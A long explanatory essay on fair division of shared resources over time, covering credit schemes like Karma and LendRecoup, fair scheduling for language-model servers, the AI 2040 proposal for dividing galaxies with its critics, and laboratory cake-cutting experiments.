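| Rule | Ann's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|
| Each has 5 units a period and lends nothing | 50 | 25 |
| Equal split each period, with unused units passed on | 75 | 25 |
| Ann repays what Ben lent | 50 | 50 |

Sharing puts 25 more units to use. The equal split gives all of that gain to Ann, and full repayment gives it all to Ben. Ann could object that she only used power he would have wasted, and that full repayment would leave her no better off than if they had never shared. Ben could reply that he is asking for exactly what he gave. If Ann repaid half, they would share the gain, and she would get 62.5 units and he would get 37.5.

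The gap can be much wider in a larger group. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example in which three people share three units a period for three periods. Two of them want 2 units every period, while the third wants nothing until the last period and then wants 6. All three want 6 units in total, but equal splits give them 4, 4 and 1. If n people share n units a period for n periods in the same pattern, the person who waits still gets 1 unit and everyone else gets n + 1. With repayment, everyone would get n.

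Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues (2018) proved in *Dynamic Proportional Sharing* that equal splits are efficient and strategy-proof and satisfy the sharing incentive, as long as people have no use for more than they ask for.

### How Karma keeps accounts

*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) describes a credit system for computer users whose demands change. Such users are common. In records from Google and the database company Snowflake, 40% to 70% of users had demands that typically differed from their own average by at least 50%.

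Each user has a fair share of f units per period. The system guarantees them a fraction α of that share and puts the rest into a common pool. Each period then works as follows:

1. Every user receives (1 − α) × f credits, as compensation for the part of their share that went into the pool.
2. Users who want less than their guaranteed amount donate the remainder. They earn one credit for each donated unit that somebody borrows.
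3. Users who want more than their guaranteed amount borrow from the pool and pay one credit per unit.
4. If there is not enough in the pool, each unit goes to the borrower who has the most credits at that point. If there is more than enough, donated units go out first, starting with those of the donor who has the fewest credits.

In one of their examples, three users share six units per period. Each has a fair share of two units, a guaranteed amount of one unit, and six credits to start with.

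| Period | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with Karma | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total with equal splits | 10 | 9 | 5 |

Everyone gets what they want in the first three periods. C wants little and saves 11 credits, while A has 6 and B has 7. When all three want more than the system has, C comes first.

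The value of α sets how much the past matters. If α is 0, the system can use all its computing power to even out people's totals. If α is 1, people can always have their full fair share, and credits only decide who gets what others leave unused.

Vuppalapati and colleagues tested Karma on Amazon's cloud with 100 users sharing fast memory, using real demands from Snowflake and an α of 0.5. With fixed shares, the best-served user's programs ran 7.8 times as fast as the worst-served user's. Equal splits in each period cut this ratio to 4.3, and Karma cut it to 1.8. Karma and equal splits both kept about 95% of the memory in use. Users who had kept their full share even when they did not need it met 17% to 60% more of their demand, on average, once they began donating.

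### Gaining by asking for less

Karma is efficient in every period, and nobody can get more useful units in the current period by lying. Overstating demand does not help in the long run either, because the liar pays credits for units they cannot use. (The proofs cover only the case where α is 0 and nobody runs out of credits.)

However, users can gain by understating their demand. Freeman and colleagues give an example for the rule that evens out totals (Karma with an α of 0). Hana, Leo and Petra share three units a period for three periods. Hana wants three units in every period, Leo wants three in both the first and third, and Petra wants three in the second.

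| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Hana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana is honest | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 3.375 |
| Hana claims to want nothing in period 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.75 |

When Hana stands aside, Leo takes all three units. Hana's total is as low as Petra's in the second period and lower than Leo's in the third, so the system gives her more in both periods.

Vuppalapati and colleagues proved that this kind of lie can't raise a person's total by more than half, or more than double a group's. The liar also has to know what everyone will want in future. With n users, a wrong guess can divide the liar's total by as much as (n + 2)/2, which should deter most people. It might not deter a person whose AI representative was very good at forecasting other people's demand.

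### Lenders who lose

A rule that evens out the total computing power each person receives over time can leave some people worse off than if they had never shared. Freeman and colleagues describe three people who each contribute 3 units a period. For nine periods they want 1, 2 and 6 units, and each person gets the full amount. In the tenth they want 9, 9 and 6. The first person has the lowest total so far, so the rule gives that person all 9 units. The second person lent one unit in each of the first nine periods but now gets nothing, not even the 3 units they contributed.

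Zahedi and Freeman proposed a stricter standard called credit fairness. A person's claim in each period is their own share, plus what they have lent, minus what they have borrowed. If someone receives less than their claim and wants more, nobody else may receive more than their own claim. Zahedi and Freeman's LendRecoup mechanism meets this standard and is efficient. In the tenth period of the example, it would give the first two people 4.5 units each and the third person, who is deep in debt, nothing.

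A simulation compared the rules for 50 users over 500 periods, based on demand at Google in 2011. With Karma (again with an α of 0.5), about 36% of users ended up with less than they would have had on their own, although even the worst-off lost only about 4%. Nobody lost with LendRecoup, but the result was less even. Relative to their shares, the worst-off user had 26% as much as the best-off, compared with 39% under Karma.

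LendRecoup is not strategy-proof. Zahedi and Freeman proved that no rule can be efficient, credit fair and strategy-proof if it treats everyone alike. Their proof uses three people who each contribute one unit per period:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana wants | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Leo wants | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Petra wants | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
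| Hana gets if honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Hana gets if she claims to want nothing in period 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

If Hana is honest, Petra is the only lender in the first period, so Petra gets the spare unit in the second. Leo has repaid his debt by the last period and can keep his own unit. If Hana lies, she also lends in the first period and shares the spare unit with Petra. Leo then borrows two units instead of one, is still in debt at the end, and has to give up his unit.

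Karma and LendRecoup each handle only one resource. The 2026 paper *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand* describes a neural network trained to divide several resources as demand changes. In tests on real records of demand, it gave people substantially more use from the resources than established rules did, at about the same level of fairness.

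These credits also treat every unit a person wants as equally urgent. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) proposes that people bid their credits instead, so they can give way when little is at stake and bid high when time is critical.

### When spare power still has some use

Freeman and colleagues also studied people who get a little value from units beyond those they need. This case probably fits private worlds better, since even a person with modest wants could use spare computing power to plan better defences.

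They call a rule efficient if it never gives a unit to someone who barely values it while someone else needs it. They proved that no efficient rule can guarantee people even a small fraction of what they would have had on their own. Suppose two people contribute one unit each, and the first needs both units while the second barely values either. An efficient rule gives both units to the first person, so the second loses the small value of their own unit.

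No efficient rule can be strategy-proof either. Suppose neither person needs anything. Any efficient rule still hands out both units, so at least one person gets fewer than two. That person can get both by claiming to need them.

The flexible lending mechanism gives up some efficiency so that it is in each person's interest to report their needs honestly. Each person starts with one token for every unit they will contribute over a fixed number of periods, and spends one token for each unit they receive. Someone who understates a need only trades a unit they need now for a later one that is worth no more.

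The mechanism guarantees people at least half as many of the units they need as they would have had alone, and some people can end up close to that minimum. Suppose 101 people contribute one unit each for 100 periods, and one of them needs a single unit in the first period and another in the last. A second person wants 100 units every period and uses all their tokens right away. Nobody else needs anything, but the system hands out every unit anyway, so it gives the first person 1.01 units a period, whether or not they need them, and takes tokens in return. By the last period, that person has enough tokens for only 0.02 of a unit. In simulations, however, everyone got at least 98% of the value they would have had alone.

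### The Virtual Token Counter

Companies that run language models face a similar problem because many customers share the same chips. Sheng, Cao and colleagues note in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) that most servers handled requests in the order they arrived, so one customer could slow down everyone else by sending many at once. Many companies limited requests per minute, but this turned customers away even when chips were idle.

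Sheng and colleagues' Virtual Token Counter measures use in tokens, which here means the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It works like this:

1. Each customer has a counter. It goes up by 1 for each token the model reads and by 2 for each token it writes, because writing takes more computing time.
2. When there is room for another request, the system picks the waiting customer with the lowest counter and takes that customer's oldest request.
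3. When a customer with nothing waiting sends a new request, the system raises their counter to the lowest one among the customers already waiting, unless it is already higher.

The third step stops people from saving up credit while idle, so Ben would get 25 units and Ann 75, just as with equal splits. Sheng and colleagues intended this. When they tested a version without the third step, a customer who had been quiet for part of the time later got far more than an equal share of the server. Without that step, someone returning to a chat service after a month's holiday could hold up everyone else for a long time. Such a delay matters less to people who expect to live for billions of years and can plan around it.

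For any two customers who both have requests waiting throughout, the difference in service is at most

2 × max(wᵢ × L, wₒ × M)

where wᵢ and wₒ are the weights for tokens read and written, L is the longest request the model may have to read, and M is the number of tokens that fit in memory at once. With room for 10,000 tokens, as in their main tests, the limit is 40,000 weighted tokens, however long the two customers keep competing. They also proved that no scheduler can guarantee a difference below 20,000 in that setting if it always fills the available memory and never interrupts a request.

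Their test with real requests replayed ten minutes of traffic from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, with 27 customers:

| Rule | Average difference in service | Tokens processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 434 | 777 |
| Limit of 5 requests a minute | 84 | 340 |
| Limit of 30 requests a minute | 309 | 747 |
| Counter without the third step | 324 | 778 |
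| Virtual Token Counter | 252 | 779 |

The strictest limit gave the most even service but wasted more than half the server's capacity. The counter was the fairest of the rules that kept the server fully busy.

*Equinox*, a later paper, questions whether tokens are the right thing to count, because many short requests and a few long ones can contain the same number of tokens but use very different amounts of hardware. Its separate scores for users and the operator depend on quantities that the scheduler has to predict.

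A scheduler that divides service evenly over several minutes can also leave some users with long waits. According to *Token Latency Fairness* (2026), under both the Virtual Token Counter and a later scheduler, DLPM, a single heavy user can make another user wait up to ten times as long for the first token of an answer. The two schedulers were only about 25% better on this measure than a system with no fairness rule.

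*Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) gives the first proofs of how close a scheduler that shares hardware fairly can come to the best possible speed. It also examines the effect on profit. If customers pay by the token and the company accepts the same requests whatever order it serves them in, its income stays the same, so a fairer order can reduce profit only by raising the cost of running the model.

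### Claimants who arrive one after another

Demand also changes when new people arrive. *No Agent Left Behind* (Kash, Procaccia and Shah, 2014) studies people who want resources in fixed proportions and arrive one at a time. It assumes a known number of people with unknown demands, and resources that cannot be taken back once allocated. This last assumption fits energy well, since nobody can recover energy that a world has already used.

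When k of n people have arrived, the system should spend at most k/n of each resource to guarantee everyone else an equal share. Kash and colleagues therefore call a division efficient if the people present could not do better with that fraction. They proved that no rule can always be both efficient in this sense and envy-free if there are at least three people and two resources.

Suppose three people will share processors and memory. The first to arrive needs 1% of the memory for every 9% of the processors, and the second needs the reverse. Together they may use two-thirds of each resource. If each held less than three-fifths of the resource they mainly need, they would use less than two-thirds of both resources, which is inefficient. So one of them, say the first, must hold at least three-fifths of the processors. If the third person has the same needs as the first, at most two-fifths of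 the processors are left, so the third person envies the first.

Kash and colleagues found two ways around this, both strategy-proof and both satisfying the sharing incentive. Dynamic DRF is efficient, but a newcomer may envy someone who arrived earlier, as long as that person has received nothing since the newcomer came. Cautious LP prevents all envy by holding back enough for any newcomer, whatever they want. In simulations using demand data from Google, the worst-off person did better under Dynamic DRF early on but better under Cautious LP by the end.

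Both require a known n, which a system serving private worlds might never have. If people can keep creating new people, k/n has no definite value, and the system must either cap the population or set the size of its reserve without a cap.

Fairness is easier when a system can take resources back. *Controlled Dynamic Fair Division* shows that a system can stay quite fair even if it adjusts existing shares less than once per arrival, and that fairness declines only slowly as the gaps between adjustments grow. Taking resources back could work for processors orbiting one star, but not between groups of galaxies that can no longer reach one another.

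### What a lifetime quota would have to measure

Credits are useful mainly because computing time cannot be stored. If a processor stands idle for an hour, nobody can use that hour later. Fuel can be stored, so a person who owned an equal share of it could pause their world for a billion years and still have that share when they returned. They would need no credits and would have no reason to lie about their plans.

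Sharing would still help with processors and with sunlight that nobody captures, but long loans are risky. A Karma credit gives its owner a place in a queue, not a fixed amount of energy. If Ben lent sunlight and came back after most stars had burned out, he might have first priority but find almost no energy left. Borrowers could protect lenders by setting aside fuel as they borrowed.

The system would also have to choose what to count. Years of experience are a poor measure because some minds and worlds take far more energy to run than others. Computations are also a poor measure when people run their worlds at different speeds. For the radiator-cooled computer described earlier, running a world 1,000 times as fast with the same radiator takes 10,000 times the power. The world gets through the same history in a thousandth of the time but uses ten times the energy. If the system counted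 only computations, that extra energy would come out of everyone else's share.

Saving energy for a colder universe makes the difference far greater. Suppose two people have equal energy, but one computes now and the other waits until each joule supports a trillion times as much computation, which is Ord's upper bound. To give them equal computation, the system would have to take nearly all the patient person's energy and give it to the impatient one. Loans have the same problem. If Ann borrowed a joule from Ben now and repaid only the computation she had done with it, Ben would eventually get back a trillionth of a joule.

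Counting energy would be better, but a full account would also have to include the matter in processors and radiators, how long each person kept it, and where it was. An equal-budget market could price all of these by treating the same resource at different times and places as different goods. Each person would then have one budget for their whole life, and nobody would prefer another person's lifetime bundle to their own. But this would require knowing in advance what people will want and what will be available, and the market would still need budgets for people who do not yet exist.

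Lifetime accounts also need a rule for people who copy themselves. Karma gives each new user the average number of credits. If it treated copies as new users, someone deep in debt could make a copy, shut down the original and continue without the debt. Copies would therefore have to inherit a share of the original's debts as well as its quota.

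## AI 2040: a plan for handing out galaxies

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group of AI forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that ends with people owning galaxies. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and their four co-authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way), and the world delays building it until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance discuss how to divide the reachable resources.

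The plan for the galaxies is not in the main text. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains that the team feared policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange. The details are tentative. In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the project's announcement on a forum for alignment researchers, a team member said they wanted to sketch a possible solution, but that in practice people should mostly be handing such problems to AI systems by then.

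### A dividend tied to computing power

The plan shares out income long before anyone reaches another star. As AI systems take over white-collar work, the US government pays a "citizen's dividend". Alexander puts it at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. It rises this quickly because the government pegs it to fast-growing computing power.

Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* gives different figures for the same scenario, in which companies pay for permits to run computers and robots, and the government passes most of the fees on to American adults. Each adult receives $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040.

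Tying the payment to computing power matters to anyone who wants a private world, because the payment then rises as the number of computers grows, and people who live on it don't fall steadily behind the computers' owners. If it were tied to the cost of living, it would buy the same goods every year while those owners grew richer.

The dividend is far from equal across countries, however. Benzinga reports that adults outside the US and China would receive an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035, when an American would get a hundred times as much. (China gets nothing because it would be having a similar boom of its own.)

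Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested something similar in a 2024 podcast. Under "universal basic compute", everyone would get a slice of the computing power behind an advanced AI model, which they could use, resell or donate. Where computing power is freely for sale, this is much the same as a dividend pegged to it, since people can sell their slice or buy computing power with their dividend. But if large companies had reserved all the chips, people with a slice could still run a world, while money might not be enough.

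Altman and OpenAI have also proposed sharing out ownership. Benzinga mentions Altman's "universal basic capital", which would distribute a small part of the wealth AI creates. A bill from Senator Sanders's office quotes an OpenAI proposal for a public fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The income from a stake can vary widely. The bill notes that Alaska's oil fund paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 but $1,000 in 2025.

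In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, Stanford objects that proposals of this kind leave the shares with the government and never explain how citizens would receive any money. *AI 2040* at least addresses this objection with its dividend.

### Equal claims and unequal buyers

In the epilogue, everyone receives a claim worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable resources, or roughly two galaxies. Auctions help decide how many galaxies each person gets, and people may sell their claims for assets on Earth. The supplement discusses making people wait before they can sell, but describes even this as somewhat paternalistic.

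*AI 2040* differs from Dworkin's island auction mainly in letting people sell their galaxies for Earth assets. Dworkin's survivors bid with clamshells, which were worthless for anything else, so a survivor who came ashore with gold had no advantage. In *AI 2040*, people who are rich when superintelligence arrives can use their fortunes to buy out everyone else.

The epilogue acknowledges that the wealthy would end up in control. In a forum post the same month, a critic of the plan accused it of treating a permanent underclass as tolerable because its members would be rich by the standards of 2026. The critic would still be grateful for such a future, and ranked it above at least 95% of the likely outcomes. Alexander has argued that even the poorest people in a future like this would own a moon.

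### What a galaxy would sell for

The concentration of ownership would depend on how many people sold their galaxies and at what price. One commenter on the project's announcement doubted that most people would sell, even if they cared little about their galaxies, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority.

A rough calculation shows when this would be true. If buyers spend a fraction f of all the wealth on Earth, W, and people offer a fraction q of the G reachable galaxies for sale, the average price of a galaxy is

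price = (f × W) / (q × G)

Households worldwide own something like $500 trillion today. A footnote in the scenario, which a reader quotes in the comments on AI Futures Project's own blog, has the average person's real wealth growing about 200-fold in the 2030s. That would make W about $100,000 trillion, or $12 million a person. With 20 billion galaxies, the prices are as follows:

| Share of Earth's wealth that buyers spend | Share of galaxies for sale | Price of a galaxy | Price of one person's 2.4 galaxies |
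|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $0.6 million | $1.4 million |
| 10% | 50% | $1 million | $2.4 million |
| 50% | 50% | $5 million | $12 million |
| 50% | 10% | $25 million | $61 million |

The commenter is right that buyers could not offer everybody a fortune. Even if they spent all the wealth on Earth, they could pay only $12 million per person, little more than a year's dividend for an American in 2040, so anyone who wanted a galaxy even slightly would probably keep it.

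But many people might not want a galaxy, and then the price would be low and a large fortune could buy many of them. Someone with $100 billion today whose wealth also grew 200-fold would have $20 trillion. At $1 million each, that would buy 20 million galaxies, or a thousandth of those within reach.

The sellers would also tend to be poor. To someone living on $10,000 a year, $2.4 million is 240 years' income. If the payments abroad stayed anywhere near their 2035 level, people in the rest of the world would sell their claims to rich Americans and Chinese, even though everyone had started with an equal share.

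### Does a thousand times the energy buy a thousand times the life?

The critic's main argument is that people with more galaxies could live longer. Rich people soon have as many mansions as they can enjoy, but extra years of life may not lose their value in the same way. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. The critic concludes that people with one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand, simply because they had less money when superintelligence arrived.

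A person who used today's average of 2.3 kilowatts, and got that energy by dropping matter into a black hole, could live on the matter in our own Moon for about 5 × 10²⁷ years. The stars of a galaxy like the Milky Way would last them about 10⁴⁶ years, if matter survives that long. Alexander's moon is therefore an enormous gift, but its owner would live for less than a billionth of a billionth as long as someone with a galaxy. Whether that is a terrible injustice depends on whether years that far off are worth as much as earlier ones.

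The sums also hold only if one person can use everything they own, but the expansion of the universe will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another. An owner of a thousand scattered galaxies could put a copy of themselves in each, but every copy would live only as long as a person with one galaxy. To live a thousand times as long, the owner would have to gather the matter in one place before it drifted out of reach, and much of it would already be too far away. The critic's argument is therefore strongest for resources that are close together and for people who count their copies' lives as their own.

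A commenter on the critic's post argued that property is also power, and that people who have much more than others use it to take what the others still have, for instance by paying for favourable laws. The critic agreed that this could happen, but thought a permanent underclass would be bad even if everyone's property stayed safe.

### Russian vouchers

The critic compares tradable claims to the vouchers Russia issued in the 1990s. Ordinary Russians received stakes in state companies, most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

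The comparison holds for the selling, but the vouchers were only partly to blame for what followed. Some of the largest fortunes came from a later scheme in which banks lent money to the government, took stakes in oil and metal companies as security, and kept them when the government did not repay. An equal handout of galaxies could fail the same way if insiders got the best ones by another route.

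Many Russians sold their vouchers because prices were soaring and they needed cash. An American with a dividend of millions wouldn't need to sell for that reason, though someone with $10,000 a year might. Russians also had little idea what their vouchers were worth. A waiting period would give people time to consult a superintelligent adviser, who could give them a good estimate of what a galaxy was worth to them. The waiting period wouldn't help people who understood the price and still needed the money.

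### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic would rather make the shares inalienable, meaning that owners could not sell them, borrow against them or lease them out for thousands of years. Similar limits already exist. Most countries ban the sale of organs, Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits, and nobody can legally sell themselves into slavery.

This would stop rich people from buying everyone else's future, but it would also stop many harmless deals. Someone who wants to stay near friends may hold a remote galaxy while a hermit holds one close to those friends, and both would gain by swapping. A person who wants nothing from space could exchange a galaxy for something they would enjoy on Earth.

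The critic doubts that much would go to waste, because nearly everyone could find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output to Earth. Output from nearby galaxies could reach Earth, but nothing sent from most of the reachable universe would ever arrive, so an owner who cared only about life on Earth would have no use for one of those distant galaxies.

A compromise would let people trade space for other space but not for Earth assets. The system could give everyone the same number of tokens to spend in an equal-budget market that sells only galaxies. The hermit and the sociable person would both get what they wanted, and nobody could use wealth on Earth to buy more space.

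People would try to get round this. A rich buyer could pay someone on Earth to bid for a particular galaxy and then run it as instructed. The system would have to detect such deals, which would be hard when the sellers were happy with them, as many would be. A milder rule would let people sell most of their claim but make them keep enough for a very long life. This would stop the poorest from selling what they need for their future, but the wealthy could still own nearly everything else.

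### Releasing the galaxies in stages

The supplement also raises the possibility of releasing a tenth of the resources now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium, and so on. Later generations would get a share, and people who sold their first claim too cheaply would have another chance.

If each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the last tenth would be handed out after ten billion years. By then, the expansion of the universe would have put most of the galaxies reachable today out of range. The system could avoid losing them by sending probes to secure them immediately and choosing the owners later. Nobody could reach a galaxy a billion light years away for at least a billion years, so there is no need to decide yet who will live there.

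The critic prefers to divide space by distance. People would share out everything within 1,000 light years now, perhaps reflecting existing wealth if politics required it. A later competition or civic process would assign each further 1,000-light-year shell. The critic likes this partly because people could correct mistakes between rounds, which they couldn't do with a one-time reward.

The first part would be a very small concession to the wealthy. At the density of stars near the Sun, a sphere of that size holds at most about 17 million stars, or one for every 500 people. Those stars are less than a hundred-trillionth of the ones within reach, but they are the closest, so people who wanted to live near Earth would mind more than one would expect from such a small share.

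The later shells would be very uneven. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, and the next large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away. Once the contests had covered our galaxy and its small neighbours, most rounds would hand out almost nothing until they reached Andromeda. Measuring each release by the number of stars in it would make more sense than measuring it by distance.

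A commenter expected people to break the process in later rounds by cloning themselves, or by having children very quickly and secretly making them loyal. Another replied that some people were already doing this openly. The critic suggested treating all of a person's clones as a single claimant, and thought that forcing children to share a parent's aims could violate the universal rights in the scenario's epilogue.

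Counting clones together applies the rule of one quota per line, so Mara can't gain by copying herself. The answer about children is weaker, because parents can raise very loyal children without coercing them. Cloning is a problem only in future rounds, so the more the system leaves for newcomers, the more it rewards people for creating them.

### A tenth for altruists

AI 2040 raises the concern that if people expect to receive whatever they can bargain for, they will spend the crucial years before the division competing for position instead of reducing the risks of AI. The critic replies that allowing claims to be bought and sold has the same effect, because money made before superintelligence would buy galaxies after it. People who want to escape the underclass would take reckless bets and fight safety rules that might delay their payday.

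One plan in the epilogue would give 10% of the resources to people who behaved altruistically. The strength of this incentive depends on how many people qualify. Suppose the other 90% is divided equally among 8.2 billion people, so that each gets one basic share. If a million people split the reward, each would get about 900 basic shares on top of their own. If 1% of the population split it, each would get eleven extra shares, and if half the population did, each would get about a fifth of a share extra.

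The critic thinks the idea is unlikely to happen and easy to game, since people would try to meet whatever definition of altruism the judges used. It could also be dangerous. In the earlier example of a researcher choosing between two risky plans, a reward of more than 1.5 quotas made a selfish researcher prefer the plan more likely to kill everyone, and an extra eleven shares would be well above that. A reward given to half the population would be too small to tempt the researcher, but also too small to have much other effect.

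### What owners may do

Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, limit what people can do with their galaxies. According to the supplement, advanced AI might have to think hard about exactly where those limits lie, including what counts as a negative experience. In the dispute over ELYSIUM, Bob's Advocate made OldSteve suffer without anyone torturing him, so whether the rules would forbid such treatment may depend on the answer.

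Some commenters thought these rules far too weak. One didn't want religious or political fanatics to control large parts of the universe because, even if nobody in those galaxies suffered, much of the good that others might have done there would be lost.

A defender of the plan answered that agreements to live and let live have worked better than religious wars, and that the obvious alternative was a war of ideas over the whole future. The system could also guarantee people the right to leave. The defender doubted that settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years.

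The objection to this is that AI could stop people from changing. A believer could tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful for ever, and others might copy the request to show they were just as devout. The defender expected few people to make such requests, and suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who do not understand what they are giving up. The rule seems sensible, but it would not stop a sincere believer who fully understands what they are giving up and still wants to commit.

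Someone also asked why the plan did not use extrapolated volition, as Yampolskiy and Roko do. The defender liked the idea but wanted a plan that an ordinary clever reader could accept as fair after one paragraph, and did not know how to explain extrapolated volition that briefly.

### Would property rights last?

Simon Lermen rejects the assumption behind all this in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026). Serious people seem to believe that OpenAI shares will soon be tradable for moons and galaxies, which he attributes to "a huge lack of imagination for the future".

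*Dos Capital*, an essay on whether investors will end up owning galaxies, lists some of the many hidden assumptions behind this view. Humans must keep most of the capital and invest it sensibly in a world of much cleverer minds. Everyone must also respect private property forever, no matter how much one person owns.

A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* defended taking seriously the possibility that existing property survives. If AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything. If it is aligned with what is morally good, it might redistribute all wealth, but that would be very hard to achieve and companies have no reason to try. AI might instead follow its developers' instructions as intended, much as it does now. Existing property could then survive because nobody had told the AI to abolish it.

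In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers another way property might fade. Well-aligned superintelligences might rule like benevolent gods and level out inequalities, perhaps after letting the wealthy enjoy their status for a generation or two. A commenter on the critic's post thought people might do this themselves, since many now accept inequality because it rewards hard work or because they hope to become rich, and neither reason would make much sense once machines did all the work.

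Lermen's doubt is a good reason not to plan one's savings around owning galaxies. It is a weaker objection to *AI 2040*, because the paper recommends that governments create these rights rather than predicting that shares in an AI company will turn into them.

Nobody could claim a galaxy under present law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating the Moon or other celestial bodies. Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, suggests that private settlements may be easier to reconcile with international law than public ones. The White House declared in November 2026 that the solar system was open to use and permanent settlement by American citizens, but it did not say who would own what.

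One reason to settle the question early is that an equal claim to distant galaxies would be worth little if someone else already controlled every launch site. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by the philosopher Will MacAskill, warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system and make its lead permanent. The Sun offers about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever captured it first could outgrow everyone else without attacking them.

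### Enforcing a claim from another galaxy

A right would be hard to enforce in distant galaxies even if everyone on Earth accepted it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in its proposal *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) that if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years. They might then prefer strengthening their own defences to punishing the attacker.

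If defending a star is much easier than attacking one, owners may be safe without any police. But people would still race to claim whatever was unclaimed, and they might use up much of the energy in the stars they reached to send more and faster probes to the next ones.

Distance also makes trade difficult, especially between people with different values. In Forethought's example, Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy and wants as much "hedonium" (matter arranged to produce pleasure) as possible. Earl lives on Earth and wants more copies of himself. They agree that Earl will make some hedonium and Andy will run some copies of Earl.

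Both could gain from this, but Earl can hardly tell from a distance whether Andy's computers are running Earls or hedonium. If Andy cheats, the news takes about two million years to arrive, and Earl will have been making hedonium all that time. Noor and Viktor would have the same trouble with their bargain over temples if they lived in different galaxies.

The *AI 2040* supplement suggests that every probe leaving for another star could carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stop the new colony from seizing other people's resources. Forethought develops this into a detailed proposal, in which the nightwatchman would always be the strongest power in its star system and no probe could leave without a copy. Earl and Andy could ask their local nightwatchmen to enforce their deal, so neither would have to trust the other. A nightwatchman might also collect taxes for things that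 benefit everyone, such as defence against aliens.

Forethought admits that this has serious drawbacks. A flaw shared by identical nightwatchmen could endanger every colony at once, and a bad set of rules could last forever. The surveillance might have to cover every large factory in a star system, which some people would find incompatible with freedom or privacy. It would conflict especially with a private world that no one may enter uninvited. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme unless there were strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen could enforce only a short list of rules.

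## Experiments on how people and language models divide resources

Experiments can help show whether people would accept any of these rules as fair, although nobody can run them with galaxies. Researchers have watched people divide small sums of money under some of the same rules, and have asked both people and language models to choose between possible divisions.

### Cake-cutting in the laboratory

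Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, recruited 136 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Essex. Each participant divided a line on a screen with one to three opponents. The opponents were computer programs that always answered honestly, though the participants did not know this. The whole line was worth 120 points to each player, and participants earned £14 on average.

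Each participant used eight procedures, seven times each. In the last two rounds of each, the screen also showed what the opponents wanted. The table shows how often participants preferred somebody else's share to their own:

| Procedure | Players | Envy-free if all are honest | Rounds with envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose | 2 | Yes | 7% |
| Both mark the middle, cut halfway between | 2 | Yes | 18% |
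| Selfridge–Conway | 3 | Yes | 29% |
| Last diminisher | 3 | No | 49% |
| Leftmost leaves | 3 | No | 64% |
| Last diminisher | 4 | No | 55% |
| Leftmost leaves | 4 | No | 77% |
| Even–Paz | 4 | No | 93% |

In "leftmost leaves", the person who made the leftmost mark gets the piece. In "last diminisher", people take turns trimming the piece, and the last person to trim it keeps it.

Participants misreported their preferences about half the time or more, often before they knew anything about their opponents. In cut-and-choose, they scored more this way than the 60 points an honest cut was worth, averaging 68 in the first round and 89 in the last. In the four-player version of leftmost leaves, honesty guaranteed 30 points, but participants averaged 23 in the first round. About 80% made at least one move that was bound to hurt them. For example, someone who had just seen an opponent take the right-hand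 piece would cut further left next time, which guaranteed a smaller piece.

Lying does not explain most of the envy under Even and Paz's method. In the first round, 97% of participants envied someone and 65% got about what an honest player would have got, so at least 62% were both envious and effectively honest. Under Selfridge–Conway, an honest player would never have felt envy, so all the envy came from participants' own lies and mistakes. Some may have been glad to accept envy in exchange for a larger share. Kyropoulou and colleagues give an example in which lying raises a player's share from a third of the total value to almost four-ninths, but the liar envies someone whose share the liar values at five-ninths.

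Over 80% of participants called each of the two-player methods fair or very fair, while fewer than half said the same of last diminisher and leftmost leaves. When asked to name the fairest procedures, 36 people listed Selfridge–Conway and only 12 listed Even–Paz. The names on the screen may have contributed to this gap, since the experimenters had called Selfridge–Conway "Super Fair" and Even–Paz "Super Fast".

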